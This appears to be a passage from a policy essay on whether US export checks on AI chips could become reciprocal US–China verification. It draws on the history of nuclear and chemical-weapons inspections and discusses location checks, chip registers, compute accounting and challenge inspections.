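Security is another reason, because a list of the country's largest clusters, with their locations and owners, would be useful to spies and saboteurs. In 2024 BIS called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive". But a data centre drawing 140 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites, and its plans usually pass through public offices. The security concern is stronger for customer names, security arrangements and what the chips are used for. The same concern applies to the Malaysian data centres whose details BIS already collects.

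American companies can also challenge the government in court. Anthropic's draft bill relies on the courts, allowing the Commerce Department to halt a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Supporters of the present arrangement can reasonably argue that independent courts make it safer to leave companies alone until something goes wrong. A rival government gains little from that protection, however. An American judge can decide whether a company has broken American law, but Chinese officials would see only the evidence that came out in court and would have no reason to treat the ruling as proof that the United States had kept an agreement.

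The Constitution imposes a more definite limit. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let workplace safety inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it ruled that hotels must have a chance to contest police demands for their guest registers before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but data centres have no comparable history of regulation.

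These cases still allow inspections. Under *Barlow's*, officials can get a warrant without evidence of a crime if they show that they chose the site under a reasonable general plan. An inspector who drew data centres at random from a national list might well meet that standard. The owner would usually have more warning than an inspector would like, although a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner. A foreign owner abroad has weaker protection, because the Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not cover an American search of a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico.

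### The need for a domestic legal basis

A president could invite inspectors to government data centres, and companies could volunteer theirs. But the government would need authority in American law to inspect private data centres over their owners' objections, so reciprocity would require legislation as well as diplomacy. Critics of one-way checks sometimes overlook this constraint.

Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to providing a basis for verification, but it is poorly suited to the task. Congress wrote it to make sure that American industry could supply the country's defence, and its confidentiality rule obstructs the sharing that verification needs. A president might declare that giving China a count of American chips served national defence, but companies would probably challenge that in court. Relying on a presidential order is also risky, because a new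 president can revoke it. The reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, and a government that had opened its own data centres in exchange for them would have stopped receiving anything in return when the president changed.

Negotiations need not wait for the missing law, because Congress can settle the details after the government has agreed to inspections in principle. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections of chemical plants, in 1997, and Congress passed the act implementing it in 1998. Under that act, officials first ask a plant's owner for consent and must seek a warrant if the owner refuses. The United States has also opened some civilian nuclear sites to international inspectors. American law can therefore accommodate foreign inspectors on private property.

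A domestic reporting system could still be worth having first, because the United States cannot reliably declare chips it has not counted. Reviving quarterly reports on large clusters would give officials a list to declare, and practice in finding errors in it, before any foreign inspector arrived. The reports would mean some work for companies, though BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all of them together only 5,000 hours a year. The greater risk is that an adversary might steal the list or a later government might use it for purposes the companies had not expected.

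Congress would also have to decide which sites to exclude. The 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. Legislators would very likely want the president to have the same power over inspections of data centres that do military or intelligence work. China would expect an equivalent, and each country could then keep inspectors out of the clusters that most worried the other.

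## How US nuclear supplier controls became international safeguards

The closest precedent for turning unilateral enforcement into reciprocal verification is in nuclear exports, where the United States went from inspecting its customers to accepting some inspection itself. From 1955 it supplied other countries with nuclear reactors and fuel on condition that American inspectors could visit them. In the 1960s it began transferring these inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting and inspection measures, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 1967 it offered to admit the agency's inspectors to American civilian sites too, though it never accepted safeguards on the terms it asked of its buyers.

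### American inspectors in Japan

President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953 to help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, calls oversight the programme's "catch". Japan signed an agreement with the United States in November 1955 and a broader one in June 1958.

The later *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* (1958), in "The World and Japan" Database, allowed the United States to sell or lease Japan uranium containing up to 2,700 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, over ten years. Japan promised not to use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose. The US government could review reactor designs, demand operating records and send inspectors to "all places and data necessary to account for" the material.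 Japanese officials could accompany the inspectors, but Japan had no matching right to inspect American reactors. If Japan broke the terms and did not correct the breach, the United States could demand its material and equipment back.

The controls also covered material that had never been in the United States. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and the American rights extended to any plutonium Japan produced with American fuel or in an American reactor. The foreign direct product rule applies similar reasoning to chips made abroad with American technology.

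The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, described its inspections in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings. The US embassy usually notified the host government about three weeks before an inspection. The inspectors compared the country's records with the AEC's, counted the fuel elements and checked serial numbers where the shipping papers listed them. They measured gamma rays from selected elements to estimate how much uranium-235 they contained, and looked for the glow that used fuel gives off under water. At research sites they also checked whether the experiments had any military purpose.

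### The transfer of 1963

American officials saw their own inspections as temporary. The 1958 agreement committed both governments to consult on using the IAEA, though the agency was less than a year old and had no inspection rules. The agency adopted its first safeguards system in January 1961, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, despite many votes against it. The congressional hearing *International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the same period, treats the choice between the IAEA and bilateral channels as still open.

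In 1965, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg gave the Joint Committee his reasons for the transfer. He argued that an international system would be more efficient and objective than many bilateral ones, and that it could prepare the way for wider arms control. He also expected other suppliers to offer nuclear knowledge and materials, and said no country could prevent the spread of weapons on its own. The United States was therefore giving up some control while its position was still strong, partly because it did not expect that to last.

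Japan was the first country to make the change. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement on 23 September 1963 ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963). The IAEA would keep a list of the American equipment and material in Japan, along with any plutonium produced from it, and inspect the listed items. While an item was listed, the United States suspended its own right to inspect it.

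The IAEA could not pass on what it learned about Japan without Japan's consent. A State Department official told the Joint Committee that the United States would not receive full inspection reports, even on countries it supplied, and would see only what the IAEA gave its Board of Governors, on which the United States had a permanent seat. If the Board found that Japan had broken the agreement, it could ask the United States to demand its equipment and material back.

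The 1963 agreement also bound the United States not to make military use of any plutonium that Japan produced with American fuel and sent back, and the IAEA could check. But the United States could substitute other material. For example, if the AEC wanted to process 5 kg of returned plutonium at a plant closed to inspectors, it could place at least 5 kg of other plutonium under safeguards, and the inspectors would visit that instead. This duty hardly constrained the American weapons programme, which had its own plutonium, but it gave international inspectors a right to enter an American site because of an agreement with a customer.

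The arrangement was to last four years, and any party could leave on six months' notice. The IAEA document *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* records an extension published in 1968.

By April 1965 the United States had completed similar transfers with 12 countries, sometimes after applying pressure. While trying to persuade Israel to accept IAEA inspection, it renewed Israel's supply agreement only for short periods. Once Israel agreed, the United States offered a ten-year extension. The agreement covered a small reactor at Nahal Soreq that used American fuel, but not a larger one in the Negev desert, because the United States had not supplied it. Many analysts believe the larger reactor later made plutonium for Israeli nuclear weapons.

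### Why buyers objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, extended safeguards beyond traded goods. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including reactors they had built themselves, but exempted the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967.

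Negotiators had considered a more equal treaty. A formerly confidential history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), records that Canada prepared a draft in 1965 that required IAEA safeguards on all parties' peaceful nuclear activities. The American draft that August used a weaker safeguards article because allies had objected to a stronger one. Safeguards received little attention at the time because the Soviet Union was more concerned about a proposed NATO nuclear force that might give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

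In 1967, however, Japan and the members of the European Community without nuclear weapons opposed the one-sided inspection requirement. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes their commercial fears that inspections might disrupt a plant's work and that inspectors might learn its trade secrets. A German company selling reactor fuel would face these risks, but its American competitor would not. The treaty also gave five states a permanent political privilege, which cheaper or less intrusive inspections could not remove.

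Fear of espionage was widespread enough that the IAEA had strict confidentiality rules. As for disruption, AEC staff had told Congress in 1965 that inspections had no significant effect on the cost of electricity. But nearly all inspections until then had been at small research reactors, so foreign companies had little reason to assume the same would be true at a large commercial plant.

### The American offer

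On 2 December 1967 President Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply the treaty's safeguards, once they were in use, to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a New Zealand newspaper report, said the United States was offering to open more than 80 reactors to inspection and would keep only six closed, all at military establishments. The count of six must have omitted naval reactors, because the chairman of the Joint Committee had said in 1965 that the United States operated 54 nuclear submarines.

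The IAEA had been inspecting four American reactors since 1962, although officials told reporters that the United States had never before publicly offered to put its nuclear facilities under international inspection. The inspections were meant to test the system and give its staff experience. In 1964 the United States added the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts, where an Argentinian inspector once arrived alone and without notice. *International Inspections in the U.S.* (Downing, 1968) reports that a ten-man team stayed at a privately owned plant in West Valley, New York, in August and September 1967 while the plant processed Yankee's used fuel.

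Before 1967, this openness had not led other countries to do the same. At the 1965 hearing, Representative William Bates complained that no other country had volunteered its reactors and said he would like "a little quid pro quo". Johnson's offer had a better chance because he made it during a negotiation in which Japan and West Germany had something to give in return.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation credits the American and British offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries. A US government account might exaggerate this, but Japan and West Germany also publicly stressed the offers' importance. Less than seven weeks after Johnson spoke, the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft with an agreed article on safeguards, which Johnson welcomed in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Japan did not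 ratify the treaty until 1976, and even then it was relying on an American promise, because the agreement that carried out Johnson's offer did not take effect until 9 December 1980.

### How much the United States opened

The delay was partly due to cost. The United States and Britain together had as many sites eligible for inspection as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at sites that had advanced designs or mattered to international competition, and Japan, Italy and West Germany agreed.

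The resulting agreement, INFCIRC/288, let the United States decide which sites were eligible and the IAEA choose among them. The first American list contained more than 200 sites. In early 1981 the agency chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full inspections, and a year later it chose two more fuel factories that only had to provide information and keep records. Until 1988 it replaced the three fully inspected sites with others about every two years. At that rate, it would have needed more than 130 years to inspect 200.

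However, the aim was not full coverage. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had chosen every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors for either inspection or reporting, so the companies that competed most directly with German and Japanese fuel makers carried some of the same burden. From 1983 to 1985 the IAEA also inspected an enrichment plant in Ohio, with unannounced visits to the halls containing its centrifuges, the machines that concentrate uranium-235.

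The terms still differed greatly from those for a state without nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Japan under the NPT | United States under INFCIRC/288 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | All peaceful nuclear activities | Sites on a list drawn up by the US government |
| Removing a site because it takes on weapons work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Moving nuclear material into weapons | Forbidden | Allowed, after withdrawing it under agreed procedures |
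| Inspection methods | Standard IAEA procedures | The same procedures at the sites the IAEA chooses |
| What inspectors try to confirm | That no material has gone from peaceful uses to weapons | That no material has left the chosen sites outside the agreed procedures |

An American site could therefore pass every inspection while the United States built more nuclear weapons elsewhere. This did not breach the NPT, which let the United States keep its arsenal. Johnson's offer addressed the commercial objection well but did little about the political one.

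Some military material came under inspection later. In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. This covered highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State, both long-standing weapons sites. The US government decided which material was surplus.

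### The Additional Protocol

After inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote a model Additional Protocol to help it find activities that states had not declared. The protocol requires states to provide more information and allows short-notice visits and environmental sampling, which can detect traces of nuclear material on surfaces. The United States signed its version in June 1998, which took effect on 6 January 2009.

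The US Additional Protocol includes the whole Model Additional Protocol but adds a national-security exclusion. The United States can refuse any access that would expose activities "with direct national security significance", or related locations and information. It can also use managed access, in which a host limits what inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment or choosing their route. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that the United States decides when and where to use managed access. The protocol still extends US reporting to mines and other places without safeguarded nuclear material.

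The United States took longer to prepare for inspections than to agree to them. The Senate approved the Additional Protocol in March 2004 on condition that the president certify adequate managed-access procedures, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*. A former State Department official told the association that the Commerce Department had been reluctant to pay for security assessments before it knew whether they would be needed. Meanwhile, the United States was urging other countries to adopt the protocol.

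Companies licensed by the NRC send their reports under the protocol to the Treaty Compliance Division of the Commerce Department's BIS. BIS, which also checks foreign buyers of AI chips, therefore already collects information from American companies for international inspectors.

The U.S. Code calls American participation "completely voluntary", and World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* describes it as largely symbolic, since safeguards exist mainly to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Participation still had some practical value, because Washington could more credibly ask other countries to accept intrusive visits if it had accepted some itself. The weapons states also followed one another to some extent. The Soviet Union offered some civilian sites to the IAEA in 1985, and China's agreement took effect in 1989. Once the American protocol was in force,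 all five weapons states in the NPT had one.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more reciprocal than the NPT because every party, including the United States and China, gives up the weapons and accepts the same basic duties. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must declare them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit a selection of plants. The main American chemical trade association supported the treaty and had helped develop its inspection procedures. Its members also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. BIS collects the industry's declarations and accompanies the inspectors. Besides the warrant rule and the president's power to refuse an inspection, Congress barred inspectors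 from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. This protects trade secrets, but it means other countries have to rely on analysis done in the United States.

### Nuclear supply compared with chip supply

The United States could change its customers' inspection terms because they wanted its reactors and fuel. AEC staff warned Congress in 1965 that competition among suppliers over safeguards would be a major threat, since a buyer could choose the seller with the weakest ones. The United States and its allies have similar leverage over advanced chips, though some buyers may be able to turn to Huawei instead. But a power reactor regularly needs fresh fuel, while a chip can work for years without further supplies, so a chip supplier's leverage depends more on whether the buyer wants the next generation.

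The nuclear precedent is weakest where a rival has its own supply. The Soviet Union did not depend on American reactors, and by April 1965 the IAEA had not inspected any sites in the Soviet bloc. Moscow nevertheless supported inspections of other countries, and it strongly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The two rivals could therefore agree on a treaty without inspecting each other. When American officials considered proposing a halt to new missile sites in 1964, they planned to verify it by "national means", meaning their own intelligence. The two countries began regular on-site inspections of each other's missile forces only after a separate treaty in 1987. China can make its own AI chips, so an agreement with Beijing would resemble the 1987 treaty more than the transfer in Japan.

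Nuclear inspectors also had something to weigh. They could compare the stock at a plant with the amount its records predicted:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is about what the IAEA assumes a state would need for a first bomb. The gap would not prove theft, because some of the missing plutonium may be stuck in pipes and a 1 per cent error in measuring the closing stock would be about 5 kg.

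Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because inspectors can count them exactly, but the models trained on them are much harder to track. Under the 1958 agreement, American rights followed the plutonium that a reactor made, which could not be copied the way a model can. If a company trains a banned model on 1,000 chips and sends copies abroad, an inspector will still find 1,000 chips. Used nuclear fuel also contains physical evidence of how long and how hard a reactor has run, but chips keep no comparable trace of past computations. Inspectors would therefore need reliable logs or some way to rerun the work.

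Separating civilian from military work would also be harder at data centres than at nuclear sites. The United States could leave weapons plants off its list of sites open to nuclear inspection and still offer more than 200. But a single large data centre might use 95,000 chips for commercial customers and 5,000 for the Defense Department. Exempting the whole site because of the military work would leave the other 95,000 chips uninspected. If managed access hid only the 5,000 military chips, the owner could move prohibited work onto them.

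An exclusion like Johnson's would do more damage in an AI agreement than it did in the NPT. The NPT did not cap the American arsenal, so the United States had no such cap to breach at its excluded weapons plants. If an AI agreement limited the training of powerful models, a country could secretly break that limit at an excluded site.

Finally, the United States had an international body, the IAEA, that could take over its inspections. Even so, the first transfer came nearly ten years after Eisenhower's announcement. In 1965 the IAEA's small inspectorate included an American, a Soviet and a Hungarian, and a country could reject an inspector it did not trust. AI has no equivalent body, although researchers have proposed several.

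The 1958 US agreement with Japan included a provision anticipating the handover to international safeguards. BIS's remote-access rule, its rule on H200 sales and the published terms of the Gulf chip agreements contain no similar provision.

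## What would have to change for the checks to become reciprocal

A clause anticipating international checks on AI chips would need more detail than the one in the 1958 agreement with Japan, because China is a rival with its own chip industry. The timed location check is a useful example, since much of the technology already exists. When the check is used for export controls, a server trusted by the US government times the replies of chips in Malaysia, Nvidia controls the keys, and BIS can see the results. Nearly everything except the timing would have to change for both the United States and China to accept it.

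### Adding chips in the United States

Reciprocal checks could use the same hardware. An H100 in Texas can sign a reply in the same way as one in Johor, and Nvidia's monitoring software could presumably run on both. But the United States has no law requiring the owner in Texas to respond to a check, and no register of where each chip should be.

The check would also have to locate chips more precisely. BIS mostly needs to know whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden country, but a party to an agreement would need to know whether each chip is still at a declared site that inspectors can visit. A reply within 1 millisecond shows that a chip is no more than 100 km from the server. That is enough to show that a chip in Dallas is not in China, but not to show which data centre in the area it is in. The owner could move 5,000 chips to an undeclared building across the city without failing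 the check.

Cameras could fill this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and then install security cameras to confirm that none leaves. Avellar and Grunewald describe similar equipment already used for nuclear material, including IAEA cameras in containers that reveal tampering and laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded item. For remote inspections of exported chips, they propose placing every camera in view of another, so that if one were blocked, another would show it. The same arrangement would work in Texas, although companies cannot buy the IAEA's own cameras.

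Trump's plans could make it more important to check chips inside the United States. On 20 November 2026 he said his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he carried this out, more of the world's computing power would be in the one country the export checks don't cover.

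### Including existing and Chinese-made chips

Some chips already in use can sign replies, as the early tests on the H100 showed. For others, Scher and Thiergart propose adding a second processor beside the chip. The most ambitious version, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a secure processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners would want strong evidence that a faulty sensor could not destroy a working chip.

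Nvidia has no keys in Huawei's chips, so China would have to install keys or accept another method. The export system's unit of measurement, TPP, does carry over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. That limit is a TPP of 256,000, or about 20 of Huawei's 910C chips. The threshold in BIS's remote-access rule is 47 times higher.

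A count of Chinese chips would best start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few plants can make the chips and many small sites may be able to train a model together. They would locate the chips on a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the plants, and then keep track of them. BIS does not have the access in China that this would require. Beijing would probably ask for equal access to the plants that make Nvidia's chips, most of which are in Taiwan. Washington cannot grant that by itself, and giving Taiwan's government a formal role in an agreement with Beijing would be contentious.

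Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Under the draft treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power use and whistleblowers. BIS's licence files would help them find American chips that China bought legally, but not smuggled ones.

### Keys and clocks that both sides can trust

In export enforcement, Washington trusts Nvidia to keep a chip's secret key away from smugglers. Under a reciprocal agreement, China would have to consider that Washington might order Nvidia to copy the key. A computer in Texas could then respond to location checks in place of a chip that had gone to a secret site. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem for location checks, and the problem becomes much harder when the government that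 might cheat has power over the manufacturer.

The two governments could supervise the creation of each key inside the chip, but only if both trusted the chip's design. They could instead attach a separate device built from parts that both had examined, as Baker and colleagues suggest for monitoring, though no such device is ready for this purpose. They could also do without keys and rely on seals, cameras and inspections, which would avoid the problem but require more visits.

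Each side would want to run its own landmark servers near the other's data centres. Either side could then falsify response times, because a signed reply proves that a chip answered a particular challenge but not when the answer arrived, which only the server records. A Chinese operator in Virginia, for example, could log 20 milliseconds instead of 1 and accuse the United States of having moved the chip. An American server in the same room could also time the chip, but if the two records differed, inspectors would have to visit.

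Each party would also need the right to start checks on the other's chips, because a government that chose when its own chips were checked would have time to bring back any it had moved. In Avellar and Grunewald's export version, BIS periodically asks the exporter or user to begin a check.

### Agreeing who sees the results

The draft treaty would place the technical body that coordinates verification under an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. It would also support independent checks by both countries, so neither would have to rely only on the technical body's findings about compliance.

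A complete list of sites is more sensitive than the rough location of one chip. A common computer security technique could keep the list secret until inspectors need part of it. Each state would hand over a digital fingerprint of every line in its chip register, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. The fingerprint does not reveal the line, but if the state later altered the line, the two would no longer match. Inspectors could pick 299 fingerprints at random and ask to see those entries and the chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. They would learn the total number of chips, but not where most of them were.

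This deals with confidentiality between governments that have agreed on a common body, but Washington and Beijing do not yet agree on what kind of body to trust. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. VOA reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He might accept a joint US–China council more readily than a UN agency, but other countries would have little reason to trust the council with their data.

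### Looking for undeclared sites

BIS's inspectors follow American goods to the companies that received them, so they have no comparable starting point for a data centre full of Chinese chips. The IAEA had a similar weakness. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency's early reliance on inspecting known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began planning inspections around a wide range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

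An AI agreement would need some form of challenge inspection, in which one party can ask to visit a site that the other has not declared. The draft treaty includes these inspections. Satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers could help the parties decide where to ask. Some of the methods American officials already use to gather intelligence on smuggling would also help, but the officials would need to reveal enough evidence to justify a request without exposing their sources.

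Even a small hidden stock could matter. Suppose China made 600,000 Huawei 910Cs and left 30,000 of them, or 5 per cent, off its register:

30,000 × 12,500 = 375 million TPP ≈ 23,000 H100s

Running at 40 per cent of their peak, these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 30 hours, and 10²⁶ in about four months. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴. A strict limit therefore requires a much more complete count of chips than a loose one, because a cheat could break it with fewer chips and in less time.

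### Deciding what follows a violation

BIS punishes foreign companies by fining them and by cutting off their supplies, for example by putting them on the Entity List. These penalties would have little effect on a government that makes its own chips, and BIS would be unlikely to use them against the US government. The draft treaty lists sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous AI development. These measures might work against a small country, but between the United States and China, the most credible penalty is that the other side would stop complying too.

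That penalty is far too large for a minor breach or a broken network cable. The parties would need smaller steps first, such as a deadline for explaining missing chips, an inspection, and a temporary shutdown of the site. The deadlines should depend on how many chips are missing. If 750 H100s disappeared, they would take about 39 days to pass 10²⁴ operations, while 20,000 would take about 35 hours. BIS currently gives a foreign government 60 days before starting to penalise the company, which would be too slow in either case.

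Someone would also have to decide whether a breach had occurred. BIS makes that decision alone for exports. If the council needed the consent of both its initial members, the accused government could block a finding against itself. An independent technical body could at least publish the evidence, leaving each government to decide how to respond.

### Why location does not reveal what a chip computes

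Suppose a site has two halls, each with 3,000 H100s. The chips in one hall answer customers' questions using an existing model, while those in the other train a banned model. Every chip is in its declared place, signs its replies to the location check correctly and takes the same time to reply. The check tests the chip's key and the distance the signal travelled, so the result does not depend on the program the chip is running. Perfect location data would therefore show inspectors where to look for a violation, but they would need another method to find one.

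The draft treaty would regulate the total computing used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would prevent new training runs on the scale of models that already existed in 2025. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent of peak speed. It also includes 10²⁶ for comparison, because California law and Biden's reporting order both use that threshold.

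| Cluster | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 750 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The 16-chip limit is reasonable given these figures, since a cluster that small would take years to break the ban. But a cluster just under BIS's remote-access threshold could break it in less than six weeks.

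Scher and Thiergart would check large sites through "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips have done, outsiders test the record, and the owner shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Over 30 days, 3,000 H100s provide 2.16 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak, a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would be banned, takes about 700,000 chip-hours, and one of 10²², which would need approval, takes about 7,000. If inspectors confirmed 2 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 160,000 would be too few for a banned run that month but more than enough for one that needed approval. Inspectors would also have to track the total over time, because five months of such gaps would add up to 800,000 chip-hours, enough for a banned run.

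Inspectors could test the record by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need the code and data, which the owner would not want to send to a rival's computers. The proposed solution is a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order".

Limiting the connections between chips would require less access. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Chips running a finished language model mostly send out text, so a group producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second at 4 bytes each would need 0.4 megabytes per second. Groups of chips training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and 2 bytes per update, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. That would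 take more than two days over a link of 1 megabyte per second, and training normally needs thousands of exchanges.

Inspectors could check such a link without reading the owner's code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build it with small changes to existing technology. But researchers are finding ways to train models with fewer and smaller data exchanges, which would make the limit less effective. The limit would also do little to stop a small model that fits on the 128 chips.

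Baker and colleagues expect every method to have weaknesses of this kind, so their 2025 paper combines six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. A government that could falsify a chip's replies would still have to get past the separate devices and keep its engineers quiet. Most of the export system's tools deal with the chip and its paperwork, and BIS has much less to offer on the other layers. The United States could begin with the human layers, since protecting whistleblowers requires no new hardware. But an engineer in China would take a far greater risk than one in the United States by reporting a secret site to foreign inspectors.

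The draft treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, as well as computing, because a better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same number of operations. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research; location checks would not help. The restriction would also be hard to reconcile with academic freedom.

### The argument for keeping enforcement one-sided

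The case for one-way checks, like that for the AI Action Plan, starts with the American lead in AI and control over the best chips. Trump has said that "Whoever wins SI wins." On this view, if the United States opened its data centres to inspection, it would give up a real advantage in return for a promise.

Some supporters of verification accept part of this argument. Scher and Thiergart write that international cooperation might not be necessary if strong export controls preserved the American lead and very strong security stopped others from stealing model weights. The federal government could then control the most advanced AI development through domestic law, at least for a while. The United States does not fully meet either condition, given the smuggling cases, the rented data centres and the lack of a binding federal system for overseeing frontier models.

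The size of the US lead also depends on whether one compares chips or models. The draft treaty suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both estimates could be right, because Chinese developers can train good models on imported, rented or less efficient chips. A lead of years in chips gives Washington bargaining power for some time, but a lead of only months in models is a weaker reason to expect that it can manage the risks alone.

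The need for secrecy is a more lasting objection. The draft treaty acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. An inspector who reruns a training job may learn how an American company trains its models. Governments could reduce this danger by starting with location checks and adding each more intrusive method only after the previous one had worked. The draft includes a staged plan. But the early stages reveal the least about compliance, so the United States would accept some risk before it learned much about China.

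A rival may also cheat. The same rules would reveal more about the United States than about China, because American companies face a free press, independent courts and employees who can speak to Congress. A secret cluster in Texas would probably be harder to conceal than one in Inner Mongolia. This imbalance is a good reason to insist on challenge inspections and reject any agreement without them. The case for rejecting every agreement is weaker, because without one Washington has no right to inspect the Chinese site. Verification only has to make it likely that a serious violation is detected before it succeeds.

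Even if the United States made its checks reciprocal, China might have its own reasons to refuse them. At the Shenzhen summit, the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Global Times argued that China's arsenal was too small for three-way negotiations to be fair or realistic. Chinese officials could make the same argument about computing. An equal limit might preserve an American advantage, and inspections would show how far behind China was.

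### The argument for converting it

An agreement could cover chips that no American supplier controls, an advantage over export controls that will grow if Chinese production does. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them, and Bessent said the same day that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China built up its own industry. Export enforcement can delay this but cannot put an inspector in a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. The strongest objection is that China might declare those data centres and hide others, so a treaty right to visit would be valuable only if inspectors had enough independent information to know when to use it.

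Making the checks reciprocal could also make them more legitimate. Malaysia might find it easier to enforce a rule that applied in Texas too, and China would have less basis for calling the checks long-arm jurisdiction. The added legitimacy would matter most to countries that want American chips but dislike the terms. It might matter little to Beijing if its main aim is to create demand for Chinese chips. Opening American sites would probably have to be part of a bargain, as it was in 1967.

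Avellar and Grunewald make the practical argument that export enforcement can test the tools. After a few years, BIS would know how often working chips fail to respond, how many alarms one inspector can resolve and how much the system disrupts data centres. Negotiators would otherwise have to guess these numbers.

A trial on exports would not test the hardest problems, because the people hiding chips from the United States are usually smugglers, who lack a government's power to order Nvidia to copy a key, close a region to visitors or instruct a power company to falsify its records. Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a well-funded state. A location check that catches resellers in Singapore might still fail against such a state.

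The trial would be more useful if it included some conditions from a real agreement, which would not require a treaty with China. A few American data centres could volunteer to undergo the same checks. Malaysia could run one of the landmark servers and compare its times with Nvidia's. Outside engineers could try to move a chip or copy its key without being caught and publish what they found, though companies would want to fix any weakness before it was published.

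### Whether denying chips first spoils the tools

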